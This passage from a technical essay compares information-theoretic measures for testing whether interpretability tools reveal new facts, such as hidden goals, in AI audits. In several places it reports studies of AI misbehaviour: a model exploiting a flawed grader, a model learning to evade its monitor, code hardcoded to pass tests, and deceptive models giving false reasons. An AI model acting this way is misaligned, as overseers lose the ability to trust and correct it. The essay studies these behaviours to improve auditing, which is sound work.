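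The objection holds when the choice of function depends on something the observer doesn't know. The post describes an example from Pimentel and Cotterell in which the processing subtracts the true mean of a distribution. The observer doesn't know this mean, and the output depends on it as well as on the data.

The same thing can happen in the toy model if the auditor does not know s. A designer who knows s can build a tool that outputs a XOR b when s = 1 and a when s = 0. The tool's output then adds 0.5 bits of mutual information to the transcript, all of which comes from the designer's knowledge of s.

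The problem is worse if the designer picks the function after seeing the test answers. For any list of answers to the four possible inputs, exactly one of the 16 functions that turn two bits into one fits perfectly, so a tool chosen that way would get a perfect score even if the answers were random. Testing on new examples with fresh answers exposes the problem.

Verbalizers have a milder form of the same problem. They are language models, so they may have learned a great deal about safety tests before they receive any activations. That prior knowledge alone could produce a sentence about a "constructed scenario" that improves an observer's predictions, and the V-information would be the same as if the content had come from the activations. V-information therefore still measures how useful an output is to an observer, but it doesn't show that the output's content came from the target model.

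### How the result depends on V

In the toy model with s = 1, the V-information about the answer depends on the choice of observer. Each entry gives this V-information in bits.

| Observer's predictors (V) | From the transcript (a, b) | From the tool output a XOR b | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant forecasts only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic regression that can also use the product ab | 1 | 1 | 0 |
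| All functions | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third observer has only one more input than the second, but it can compute XOR as a + b − 2ab, so the tool's advantage disappears. If V is too weak to draw simple conclusions from the transcript, almost any tool that draws them appears to reveal something new, provided the observer can read its output. As V expands toward all functions, the result approaches that of the previous section, where no tool can add anything to a transcript that determines the answer. The table compares the two sources separately. *Conditional probing* (2021) introduces *conditional V-information*, which covers an observer who has both.

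Medical imaging provides a similar example with real data. In *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric*, Lu, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) added artificial lesions to brain scans, degraded the images and trained a network to restore them. They also trained networks of five sizes to detect the lesions. In one setting, the smaller networks did better with the restored images, while the larger ones did better with the degraded images. The restoration could not add mutual information, and it had presumably removed details that only the larger networks could use.

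Lu and colleagues computed V-information on the training images, which can make large networks look better than they are, but a standard accuracy measure on separate test images showed the same reversal. The reversal did not occur in a harder task with three possible answers, where the restored images remained better for networks of every size, although the gap nearly closed. A tool's summary of a transcript could likewise help a weak reader but be less useful to a strong reader than the transcript itself.

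The choice of V can also change a qualitative conclusion. Ethayarajh and colleagues used the language model BERT to measure how much tweets reveal about whether people had labelled them as hate speech, offensive or neither. The full text gave 0.724 bits, and 50 potentially offensive words alone gave 0.490 bits, or 68% of the total. Using DistilGPT2, Zhang and colleagues got 0.649 bits from the text and 0.563 from a list of offensive words, or 87%. The rest of the text seems to matter a good deal in the first result but hardly at all in the second, though V may not explain the whole difference because the two studies set up the task differently.

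A negative result also depends on V. Xu and colleagues tested methods that try to remove sensitive attributes, such as race or gender, from data. The methods hid the attribute from the kind of network they were trained against, but other kinds could still recover it. Similarly, an observer might find traces of a hidden goal where another observer found none.

Researchers can make it harder to choose a flattering V by fixing it before they see the results and by reporting results for observers of several strengths. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) fits both linear and nonlinear predictors, then expresses a probe's score as a share of the gap between what simple inputs predict and what the full input predicts. If the predictors are too weak to extract everything from the full input, the gap is underestimated and the probe's share is overestimated.

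### People and frontier models as observers

No one can list the predictors available to a human auditor. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, tried to address this problem with a survey. They wanted to know whether product listings on Etsy had become more informative to AI agents after the release of ChatGPT, and whether they had also become more informative to people. Each participant read 20 listings, chose whether to take each product, and estimated the chance that someone who saw the listing would guess that choice. Based on 525 participants' answers, the estimate for people was 0.015 bits lower for the newer listings, which is indistinguishable from no change, while the estimate for machines rose by 0.143 bits.

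The human figure depends on people's estimates of their own predictability, and on the assumption that, before anyone saw a listing, their choices were equally unpredictable in both periods. The method would not work for an audit, because auditors lack the inside knowledge of what the target model computes that shoppers have of their own choices.

The machine figure has a different weakness. GPT-5-mini made the choices about the listings, but Frey and Ethayarajh could not fine-tune it, so they fine-tuned a much smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict them. The figure therefore measures the information that Llama can use. When they varied the models and the wording of the prompts, they still found an increase, but its size varied by almost a factor of two, with most estimates between 0.09 and 0.17 bits.

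Naming a frontier model does not fully specify V either, because V also includes the model's prompt, tools and budget. In Liu and Yang's experiment, GPT-6 Astra explained small networks much more reliably once it could run calculations. Fine-tuning can also make V too broad, because it relies on examples with known answers, which an auditor looking for an unfamiliar kind of hidden goal does not have.

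More generally, V-information describes the best predictor in V, and a real observer may use a worse one. In *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, Wu (2026) describes two systems with identical evidence, worth 1 bit of V-information to each. One always answers correctly, but the other does not use the evidence and is wrong half the time. Restricting V to the one rule an observer follows does not solve this, because if that rule is ever completely certain of a wrong answer, its log loss is infinite and the subtraction that defines V-information may be undefined.

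It is also doubtful that people satisfy optional ignorance. Frey and Ethayarajh hold that human learners do, and a person can in principle disregard a bad explanation, but an auditor who has just read a fluent, false account of a model's motives may be unable to disregard it. V-information is never negative, so it cannot measure the resulting harm.

A more direct approach is to give auditors cases with known answers, ask for their probabilities with and without the tool, and compare the average log losses. This doesn't require specifying V, and the measured gain can be negative if the tool makes the auditors' predictions worse. The result applies only to those auditors, with their training and time limit.

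## Other measures for observers with limited computation or data

V-information assumes that an observer can use the best predictor in V, no matter how much data or time it would take to find. An auditor with ten known examples of hidden goals may only find a much worse predictor. Several other measures account for what the observer still has to learn or how long it can compute.

### An observer with beliefs and a small sample

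Bayesian mutual information, which Pimentel and Cotterell proposed, uses an observer's actual forecasts instead of the best available ones. The observer is an agent that starts with prior beliefs and updates them on a dataset D. Write q for the forecasts it then makes. Its information from a tool output W about the question Y is the drop in its average log loss:

H_q(Y|D) = E[−log₂ q(Y|D)]

I_q(W → Y|D) = H_q(Y|D) − H_q(Y|W,D)

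The average E is taken over what actually happens rather than what the agent expects, which matters when the agent is wrong about the tool. Suppose Y is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, and the tool answers at random, but the agent is initially two-thirds confident that the tool is right. Without the tool, the agent's loss is 1 bit. With the tool, its average loss is ½ log₂(3/2) + ½ log₂ 3 = 1.085 bits, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits. Averaging over the agent's own beliefs would instead give a gain of 0.08 bits. An auditor who reports feeling better informed after reading a tool's output is describing something like this second figure.

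Pimentel and Cotterell prove that processing can raise Bayesian mutual information, using the mean-subtracting example from the previous section. C is a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean m, and Y is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(C−m)). The agent knows this rule but not m. If it sees C, it has to average its forecast over every mean it considers possible, but if it sees C − m, it can apply the rule directly and reach the lowest possible loss. Subtracting m therefore raises the Bayesian mutual information with Y, although it leaves ordinary mutual information unchanged because it is reversible.

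An agent with little data can also do worse with a richer input. Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes to label the grammatical relations between words, using datasets that ranged from one example to a full collection of annotated sentences. With few English examples, activations from BERT and similar models gave negative information because the probes overfitted, while the simpler fastText vectors gave positive information.

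As the data grow, Bayesian mutual information approaches ordinary mutual information, provided the prior gives some weight to the true distribution. If the prior rules out the true distribution, the limit is V-information, with V containing the forecasts that the prior allows. Both results need some technical conditions. Mutual information and V-information therefore describe what an observer could get with unlimited data.

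In an audit, the same verbalizer could score below zero for a novice and above zero for an auditor who has worked through fifty solved cases. The score is easy to compute if the auditor's forecasts are on record and the true answers are known. Otherwise, a researcher has to estimate both the auditor's beliefs and the truth, which Pimentel and Cotterell warn may be harder than estimating mutual information.

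### When preprocessing helps a classifier

Engineers often clean up images before classifying them, although by the data processing inequality this adds no information. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, analyse when this preprocessing helps. They first prove that it never improves the accuracy of a classifier that knows the true probabilities, then study a classifier that has to learn from examples.

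Their data come from two equally common classes in d dimensions. Each class is a cloud of points around its mean, with means μ and −μ and the same noise σ in every direction. The classifier estimates each mean by averaging N labelled examples, and assigns a new point to the nearer estimate. The preprocessing projects every point onto k dimensions, with k smaller than d, in a way that preserves μ and discards only noise. Let r = ‖μ‖/σ measure how well separated the classes are. In high dimensions, the error rate on the raw data is approximately

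Q( r / √(1 + (1 + d/(2r²))/N + d/(4r²N²)) ),

where Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. After the projection, k replaces d. This makes the square root smaller, so the error rate falls for every finite N.

With r = 1.5, 2,000 dimensions and 100 labelled examples per class, the formula gives an error rate of 26%. Projecting onto 1,000 dimensions lowers it to 20%. With 5,000 examples per class the two rates are 7.5% and 7.1%, and with unlimited examples both are 6.7%. As the number of examples grows, the relative improvement rises from zero to a peak and then shrinks back towards zero. The peak is higher when the classes are easier to separate. Turgeman and Tirer found the same rise and fall when they trained neural networks on noisy photographs, whether they denoised the images or used an encoder to reduce each one to 256 numbers.

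This gain comes from extra data as well as computation. Building the projection requires knowing the direction of μ or estimating it from unlabelled examples. In one experiment, the denoiser trained on 15,000 clean images that the classifier never saw. An interpretability tool trained on a large collection of activations could similarly help an auditor who has few labelled cases, but a fair comparison should let the baseline method learn from the same collection. If the theory carries over, the tool's advantage should shrink as the auditor gathers more labelled cases.

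### The cost of learning to read an activation

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure in bits how hard it is to learn to predict labels from a model's activations. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations x, but only Alice has the labels y, such as each word's part of speech. Alice has to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they already shared a probe p, the message would take −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ) bits, which is the probe's total log loss. Bob has no probe, so the message needs additional bits to let him obtain one.

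One solution is the online code. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without using a model, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger and larger blocks. If the first block has n₁ labels and pᵢ is the probe after i blocks, the total is

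L = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1).

A probe that learns from few examples makes the message short. The alternative is the variational code, in which Alice also sends the probe's weights, using less precision for weights whose exact values matter less. With either code, using the activations cannot shorten the message by more than the mutual information on average.

Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo, an early language model. They compared real parts of speech with a control task, in which each word had a random tag that a probe could only memorize. At the lowest layer, a standard probe was right 93.7% of the time on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so judged by accuracy, the activations encoded the random tags better. The online code took 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random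 tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

Code length also separates trained networks from untrained ones, which mutual information cannot do. Voita and Titov replaced every layer of ELMo above its word vectors with random weights. On part-of-speech tagging, accuracy at the first of these layers fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. The variational and online codes usually agreed, but when the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random version of the second layer and the online code was shorter for the trained one.

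The toy model shows what this measure implies for a tool. Let s = 1, so that the answer is a XOR b, and suppose the observer has to learn this rule from solved cases. For each value of the evidence, the observer predicts the answer 1 with probability (ones seen + 1)/(cases seen + 2), and updates after every case. If the four inputs are equally frequent, the answers take the following total numbers of bits to encode.

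| Solved cases | No evidence | Transcript (a, b) | Tool output a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.3 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,005 | 32 | 18 |

With the tool, the observer has to learn only two rules instead of four. The difference is a sizeable share of the total bits after eight cases, but only 14 bits out of about a thousand after a thousand cases. Logistic regression never extracts any information from this transcript, so the tool's advantage measured by its V-information is a full bit per case. The observer here can learn XOR, and most of the extra bits it needs to do so come in the early cases.

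Code length grows with the number of labels, so the code lengths of two tools are comparable only on the same cases. Pimentel and Cotterell prefer their own measure partly because it converges to a finite value as the dataset grows.

### A short seed and a million bits

Some facts would take an observer too long to work out, however much data the observer has. For example, a program can expand a random 128-bit seed into a string of a million bits. The seed determines the whole string, so the string's Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits. But if the program is a good pseudorandom generator, the string looks like a million coin tosses to any fast observer who lacks the seed.

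Cryptographers define entropy for such observers using efficient tests. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient test accepts samples from one noticeably more often than samples from the other. In *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function*, Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues (1999) say that a distribution has computational entropy of at least k bits if it is indistinguishable from some distribution with k bits of Shannon entropy. The million-bit string therefore has a million bits of computational entropy, although its input had only 128. They also prove that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs, and none exist if P = NP.

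Andrew Yao had proposed a different measure in 1982. Meyer, Raza and colleagues (2025) explain in *Computational relative entropy* that it measures how far a string can shrink when the programs that compress and restore it must both be efficient. The two approaches agree for an observer with unlimited computation. Reyzin (2011) reports in *Some Notions of Entropy for Cryptography* that, for an observer with limited computation, Yao's measure can give a higher value than the other approach but never a lower one.

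Under these definitions, a short tool output can help a limited observer far more than its length suggests. An output of b bits carries at most b bits of mutual information about anything, but a tool that returned the 128-bit seed would let a fast observer reproduce the entire string, removing a million bits of computational entropy.

A theorem seems to forbid this, but its guarantee weakens as the side message gets longer. Reyzin describes the theorem for a close relative of computational entropy, where a side message with 2^b possible values lowers the entropy by at most about b bits. If no test of a given size had an advantage greater than ε before the message, the guarantee afterward allows an advantage of up to 2^b × ε. A test with the output of one particular seed built in already has an advantage of about 2^−128, so multiplying by 2^128 allows an advantage of about 1, which makes the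 guarantee empty. The limit of about one bit can still be meaningful for a yes-or-no flag, because the allowed advantage only doubles, but the limit for a paragraph of text from a verbalizer usually won't be.

Computational entropy is difficult to use in an audit. *Inaccessible Entropy I* (2020) notes that such measures are useful only as lower bounds, which show that a distribution behaves as if it had at least a certain amount of entropy. Establishing such a bound for a language model would require ruling out every efficient test, and an auditor can only try some of them. Meyer and colleagues propose a measure that is closer to an auditor's task. It is the rate at which one kind of error becomes rarer as an efficient test receives more samples, while the other kind is kept rare. But they define it for quantum states, in the limit of ever larger problems, so it doesn't give a figure for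 a particular model.

### Separating structure from randomness

A million pseudorandom bits and a million bits of chess games may both be hard to predict, but only the games reward study. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, divide the information in data X into a part that an observer can learn and a part that stays unpredictable. They consider every program P that can, within a time limit t, both generate samples and calculate the probability of any given string. The best program, P*, minimizes

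|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the best program, and the time-bounded entropy is the loss that remains:

S_t(X) = |P*|

H_t(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Finzi and colleagues prove that when a generator stretches k bits into n, the output has a time-bounded entropy between n − 2 − nε and n + c for an observer limited to polynomial time, and an epiplexity of at most c + nε. Here ε is the best advantage any efficient test has, and c is a constant. The million-bit string therefore has almost a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. The theorem covers families of generators with ever longer seeds, so a single 128-bit seed is an idealized example.

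Finzi and colleagues use the two quantities to explain three apparent paradoxes. The first is that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned superhuman chess from little more than the rules, even though information theory implies that deterministic processing cannot create information. To measure such effects, they trained language models to predict the outcome of cellular automata, in which simple rules repeatedly update a row of cells. They compared three rules that were about equally simple and ran for the same number of steps. One produced patterns with little of either quantity, another produced almost pure randomness, and the third produced a mixture with a lot of learnable structure.

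The second paradox is about order. In Shannon's theory, an observer gains the same total information from learning X and then Y as from learning Y and then X. Finzi and colleagues prove that this fails for time-bounded entropy if Y is a one-way rearrangement of X. They also trained models on chess games written with the final board either after the moves or before them. Putting the board first made the games harder to predict and raised the epiplexity. Models trained that way were better at evaluating positions.

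A model may learn more than the process that generated its data contains, contrary to the third supposed rule. For example, a crime writer can choose the murderer first, whereas a reader has to infer who it was. Similarly, models without enough computation to simulate the third cellular automaton step by step appeared to learn more and more of its larger patterns, such as shapes that travel and collide. Once there was enough computation for that simulation, the best model became much simpler and the epiplexity fell abruptly.

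An auditor who has a network's weights still cannot follow every step of its computation. A description in terms of plans or features could therefore be the best thing for a limited observer to learn, even if it is longer than the underlying rule.

No one can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The quicker method adds up how far the loss at each training step exceeds the final model's loss, and closely resembles the online code of Voita and Titov. The quicker method is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and does not guarantee that the resulting program meets the time limit. A more rigorous method, which takes two to ten times as long, trains a student network on data from a teacher and adds up the differences between their predictions. The two methods mostly rank datasets alike, but the quicker estimates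 are typically several times larger, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the numbers of bits.

Epiplexity also doesn't distinguish the structure an auditor cares about from other structure. When Finzi and colleagues directly compared three kinds of data, web text had more epiplexity than chess games or small images. A verbalizer's fluent prose could score well on this measure even if everything it stated about the target model were false. The conditional versions, S_t(Y|W) and H_t(Y|W), address a specific question by considering programs that receive W and predict Y. They resemble description-length probing with a time limit, and V-information that also counts the effort of finding the predictor as well as using it.

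### Choosing among the measures

An auditor usually starts with a specific question and some cases with known answers, so the measures in the first five rows below are a better fit. The last three are more useful for explaining why a tool can help at all.

| Measure | What limits the observer | Can processing raise it? | Can researchers estimate it for a language model? | Chosen question Y or structure in general? |
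|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Nothing | No | Poorly, when the evidence is activations | Y |
| V-information | The predictors in V | Yes | Yes, with labelled cases | Y |
| Bayesian mutual information | Prior beliefs and the data seen so far | Yes | Yes, with known answers and recorded forecasts | Y |
| Bits saved in description-length probing | The cost of learning a probe | Yes | Yes, by training probes on labelled activations | Y |
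| Accuracy after training on finite data | The number of labelled examples | Yes | Yes, with separate test cases | Y |
| Computational entropy | Only efficient tests are available | Yes | No, because it involves every efficient test | The randomness of any chosen variable |
| Time-bounded entropy | Running time | Yes | Approximately, from a trained network's loss | Randomness in general, or Y in the conditional version |
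| Epiplexity | Running time | Yes | Roughly, from learning curves | Structure in general, or Y in the conditional version |

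## Defining "new" as a gain over a baseline

Most auditors already have a transcript when they turn to a tool, so they need to know what the tool adds to it. Conditional V-information measures this and provides a working definition of "new". A tool's output W reveals something new about a question Y, for an observer with predictors V and a baseline B, if

I_V(W → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,W) > 0.

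Here H_V(Y|B) is the V-entropy of Y given only the baseline B, and H_V(Y|B,W) is the V-entropy of Y given both B and the tool output W. Anyone who claims that a tool "revealed" something therefore has to specify Y, V and B.

*Conditional probing* proposed this definition to replace a simpler comparison. Researchers used to train one probe on a model's activations and another on a baseline, such as vectors that represent each word without its context, and subtract the baseline probe's score from the other. The difference is misleading when the activations and the baseline hold different parts of the answer.

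In the toy model, suppose a tool reports only s AND b, the third entry of the activation, to an observer who can use any function but does not know s. The report alone gives 0 bits about the answer because it omits a, whereas the transcript alone gives 0.5 bits. Subtracting the transcript's score from the report's gives −0.5 bits, which makes the tool look worse than useless. But an observer with both can compute the answer, a XOR (s AND b), so the conditional gain is +0.5 bits.

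*Conditional probing* gives both probes the baseline B, joined to the activation in one and to a row of zeros in the other. In RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, the older method suggested that part-of-speech information fades in later layers. The conditional method showed that only the information already available from the word itself fades.

On sentiment, ELMo's first contextual layer showed a gain of 0.18 bits over the baseline with the older method and 0.17 with the conditional method. In theory the conditional gain cannot be lower, because adding the baseline to the activation cannot raise the best achievable loss. The reversal must come from estimation error, so a gain of about 0.01 bits may not be real.

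Conditional V-information is never negative if V lets the observer ignore W while still using B. It can be positive even when W adds no mutual information, as with the XOR tool and the logistic regression. By this definition, a tool can reveal something new by doing a computation that the observer cannot.

### Scoring written explanations

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) uses the definition to grade explanations that people or language models write for an answer. If the question is "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer is "refrigerator", an explanation that only says mushrooms stay fresh in the refrigerator explains nothing. Chen and colleagues use this kind of restatement as the baseline. They fine-tune one copy of T5, a language model, to predict the answer from the restatement, and another to predict it from the restatement plus the explanation. The REV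 score is the average increase in the log probability of the answer from the first copy to the second.

Human-written explanations scored 0.79 on one set of commonsense questions and 0.08 on a set of sentence pairs, where most explanations followed a template such as "A implies B". The score doesn't measure whether the answer is right, and explanations for wrong answers scored about as well as those for right ones. GPT-3 answered 77% of questions correctly and its explanations scored 0.92, while LaMDA, a Google model, answered 59% correctly and its explanations scored 0.99.

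A more serious problem is that the baseline contains the answer. A good enough reader could recover "refrigerator" from the restatement, leaving nothing for any explanation to add. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) reported in *RORA* that, on a set of true-or-false questions, REV gave −0.038 to relevant facts written by people and 0.147 to a sentence that merely stated the answer. Among four language models, it ranked Flan-T5's explanations highest, although human judges rated them lowest.

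Removing the answer from the baseline does not solve the problem. When Jiang and colleagues used only the question as the baseline, the human-written facts scored 0.121 and the bare answer 0.673. To fix this, they identified words that give the answer away and trained the evaluator to ignore them, using copies of each explanation with those words changed. The facts then scored 0.115 and the bare answer 0.038.

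In an audit, unlike in this task, the auditor does not know Y, so a tool that states the correct answer is ideal, and B must not include that answer. Leakage is still a problem if whoever produced W knew the answer, as a researcher who labels features by hand might.

### Choosing the question

Researchers need to be able to establish Y without the tool, as they can for properties they trained into the model. If a judge model decides Y by reading internal readouts, as in the audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, those readouts are bound to predict Y well. A sign of this circularity is that nobody can say what Y would be when the tool is unavailable.

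Transcript-level questions are easy to label and suit tools meant to save reading time. Processing-level questions are harder to label, but they are the only ones on which a tool can give an ideal reader new information. If a question presented as processing-level is actually transcript-level, the tool's gain will tend to disappear as stronger readers read the same transcript.

The gain also depends on how detailed the question is. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that if two representations hold the same information about a detailed question, they also hold the same information about any coarser question that it settles. The reverse is false, so a tool might help an auditor tell which of two goals a model has without helping them tell whether it has a hidden goal at all. The gain should therefore be measured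 on the question that the auditor's decision depends on.

### Choosing the baseline

A weak baseline makes almost any tool look informative. The table lists four common choices, from weakest to strongest.

| Baseline | Reason to choose it | Sign that it is a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | The auditor needs a forecast before the model acts | The gain disappears once the observer reads the model's written reasoning |
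| Full transcript | Auditors usually have it | The gain disappears after a few follow-up queries |
| Transcript and query results | It matches what an auditor with black-box access can collect | The loss is still falling as the number of queries grows |
| Transcript, query results and the model's stated reasons | Asking the model is often the cheapest alternative to a tool | The reasons are false, and reading them raises the observer's loss |

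In the toy model, a single query with b = 1 reduces the information the activation adds from 0.5 bits to zero.

The baseline can also include the model's written reasoning. Anwar and colleagues extend their accuracy bound to a monitor that also reads the model's activations, where I is now the information that the activations add to the prompt and reasoning together. Information the model has already written down therefore doesn't count as a gain from the activations, but it would if a developer compared an activation monitor with a prompt-only monitor.

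A model's stated reasons are the most difficult case because a deceptive model may give false ones. If all the test models explain themselves honestly, a tool may have little to add. That result would not apply to deceptive models, for which the tool is needed most. It is therefore better to report the gain separately for models that give honest explanations, false explanations and no explanations.

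Simple features of the text belong in the baseline too. Zhang and colleagues test whether a feature is sufficient by checking whether the full text adds any V-information beyond it. In the human preference data they studied, the difference in length between two responses often predicted which one people preferred. An auditor could run the same test with prompt length, topic or a list of suspicious words as the feature.

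### Choosing the observer and the budget

*Conditional probing* recommends choosing V for reasons outside the theory. In an audit, the obvious consideration is who will use the tool. Human auditors are the most relevant observers, but they can rarely judge enough cases to measure a small gain. A prompted frontier model can judge thousands and needs no training cases, although its stated probabilities may be poor. Fine-tuning usually improves those probabilities but requires many cases with known answers. A linear probe takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it cannot read a transcript as a person would, so a tool's measured gain over it may include what a person would learn just by reading the transcript.

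One sign of a bad choice is that a slightly stronger observer gets no gain, as in the toy model. Almudévar and Ortega call two sources equivalent for an observer if neither adds anything to the other. I_V(B → Y | W) is therefore worth measuring too. If it is zero, the tool's output could replace the transcript for that observer.

The budget covers reading time, queries and computation. Giving the observer the same budget with and without the tool is fair, because an observer without the tool could use the extra resources for more queries. It is less clear whether to count the resources used to build the tool, since a developer builds it once and can use it in many audits. If the baseline loss is still falling when the budget runs out, the tool may only have saved the observer some work. Reporting the gain at several budgets would show whether this is the case.

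### The error that comes from the monitor

Conditional V-information compares the best predictors in V, but an experiment measures real observers, which may do worse. Anwar and colleagues write a real monitor's expected log loss as the lowest loss possible within V plus an excess, δ, which is never negative. Let δ_B be the excess when the monitor has only the baseline, and δ_BW the excess when it also has the tool output. Subtracting one loss from the other gives

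measured gain = I_V(W → Y | B) + δ_B − δ_BW.

So a tool can produce a positive measured gain without adding V-information, by helping the monitor avoid mistakes with evidence it already had. If the tool's output confuses the monitor, the measured gain can be negative even though a better predictor in V would benefit from it.

Always making the same guess can be far more accurate than using a monitor. Anwar and colleagues trained a language model on maths problems with a flawed grader that accepted any negative number. By the end of training, the model exploited the flaw in 99% of its answers, so always guessing "exploit" would have been right 99% of the time. A monitor that read the prompt and the model's reasoning was right only 32% of the time. When training also rewarded the model for getting past the monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell to 6%.

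The excess also explains why a real monitor can do better with less informative evidence. Anwar and colleagues consider questions about a model's output, such as whether its code cheats on a test. The prompt and output contain everything the written reasoning could reveal about such a question, so an ideal monitor never does worse by reading the output instead of the reasoning. In one example, a model wrote a function that worked only for the two test cases it had seen, and wrote in its reasoning that it could "hardcode the results". A weak monitor, however, may understand that remark more easily than the code.

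Write X for the prompt, Z for the reasoning and O for the output. The monitor has a lower loss with the reasoning when

I_V(Z → Y | X) − I_V(O → Y | X) > δ_Z − δ_O.

A monitor can do better with the reasoning than with the output either because the reasoning contains more V-information or because the monitor makes fewer mistakes with it. As an invented example of the second case, suppose the best predictor in V has a loss of 0.30 bits with the output and 0.40 bits with the reasoning. If the real monitor loses a further 0.25 bits with the output but only 0.05 with the reasoning, its total loss is lower with the reasoning (0.45 bits) than with the output (0.55 bits). Similarly, an auditor might judge a model more accurately from a verbalizer's short summary alone than from the summary and a long transcript together.

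Anwar and colleagues also bound a monitor's shortfall from an ideal one, ε, by the sum of two errors. The *information gap* measures how badly the monitor predicts what the model will do, given the model's prompt and reasoning. The *elicitation error* measures how badly the monitor judges whether a given output has the property in question. The accuracy lost is at most √(2ε), with ε in nats. The accuracy bound is loose, because a shortfall of only 0.02 nats allows a loss of 20 percentage points.

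Examples of the model's behaviour can reduce the information gap, and using the model to monitor itself removes it. A more capable monitor, or one with more time to think, can reduce the elicitation error, which Anwar and colleagues expect to be the larger problem with current models. Their breakdown, unlike the formula for the measured gain, assumes that the prompt and output determine Y, apart from chance. They say it is unclear whether the breakdown applies to properties of the computation itself, such as a model's awareness of its situation.

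### Control tasks

A trained observer can also score well by memorizing. For example, a probe for parts of speech might learn that "walk" is usually a verb without finding any grammar in the activations. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, each word has a fixed random label, as in Voita and Titov's later experiment. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In part-of-speech tagging, they found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

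*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still recommends the check and takes high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the property, but selectivity can be misleading. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting a language model was 74% accurate on random labels, about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. Judged by selectivity, it would be the worst probe in the study, but another test there suggested otherwise. Activations usually identify the word, so they also help a probe look up that word's random label. Including the word in the baseline deals with this more directly, because the observer can then memorize labels equally well with and without the activations.

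Other control tasks test for a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's reasoning would work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, so they had found more than position. On average, their probability of ranking a random success above a random failure was higher than the control's by 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

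Audits need a similar control because test sets often include many transcripts from each target model. Suppose researchers have 20 target models with 50 transcripts each, and split the transcripts at random into training and test sets. The observer could learn to recognize each model from the style of the tool's output and remember whether that model had a hidden goal. To check for this, researchers can give each model a random label and see whether the observer predicts it on the test transcripts. Keeping all of a model's transcripts on the same side of the split prevents this.

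### Estimating the gain

The following procedure estimates the gain and checks for the most common errors.

1. Fix the question, baseline, observer and budget before looking at any results. Collect cases with known answers and set aside whole target models for testing.
2. Train or prompt the observer on B, with a blank in place of W, and record its log loss on the test cases.
3. Do the same with B and W. The average drop in loss is the measured gain.
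4. Shuffle W among the cases and repeat the training and testing.
5. Strengthen the baseline with better training, more queries or more time, and measure the loss again both with and without W.

Shuffling works because it makes W independent of B and Y together. *Conditional probing* proves that the true gain is then zero, so any gain still measured is an error. The observer has to be retrained on the shuffled outputs, because one that had learned to rely on the real outputs would do badly on shuffled ones and make the tool look better than it is. A single shuffle can give a misleading result by chance, so *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) averaged the results of ten random shuffles of its target values.

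Researchers can also shuffle W only among similar cases. For example, a tool may report test awareness more often on benchmark problems than in ordinary conversations. Shuffling its outputs within each group keeps that difference but breaks any link to individual cases. If the shuffled outputs give the same gain as the real ones, the observer has learned from the tool only which group each case belongs to.

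In a hypothetical audit, 20% of the models have a hidden goal. The test set contains 400 cases, and the baseline is the transcript.

| Evidence | Observer's training | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | None | 0.72 |
| Transcript | Original | 0.62 |
| Transcript and tool output | Original | 0.55 |
| Transcript and shuffled tool output | Original | 0.63 |
| Transcript | Improved | 0.56 |
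| Transcript and tool output | Improved | 0.55 |

With the original training, the tool lowers the loss from 0.62 to 0.55 bits, a gain of 0.07. The shuffled outputs give no gain, so the improvement does not come from the extra text alone. But better training lowers the loss with the transcript alone to 0.56 bits, and the gain shrinks to 0.01.

At least 0.06 bits of the original baseline loss therefore came from the observer's error. The transcript already contained most of what the tool seemed to reveal. The tool may still be useful to an auditor who reads transcripts no better than the original observer, but the result is weak evidence that it found something the transcript did not show.

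The last row of the table is essential. If better training had also lowered the loss with the tool, from 0.55 to 0.49 bits, the gain would still be 0.07, but comparing the improved baseline with the old 0.55 would have hidden it.

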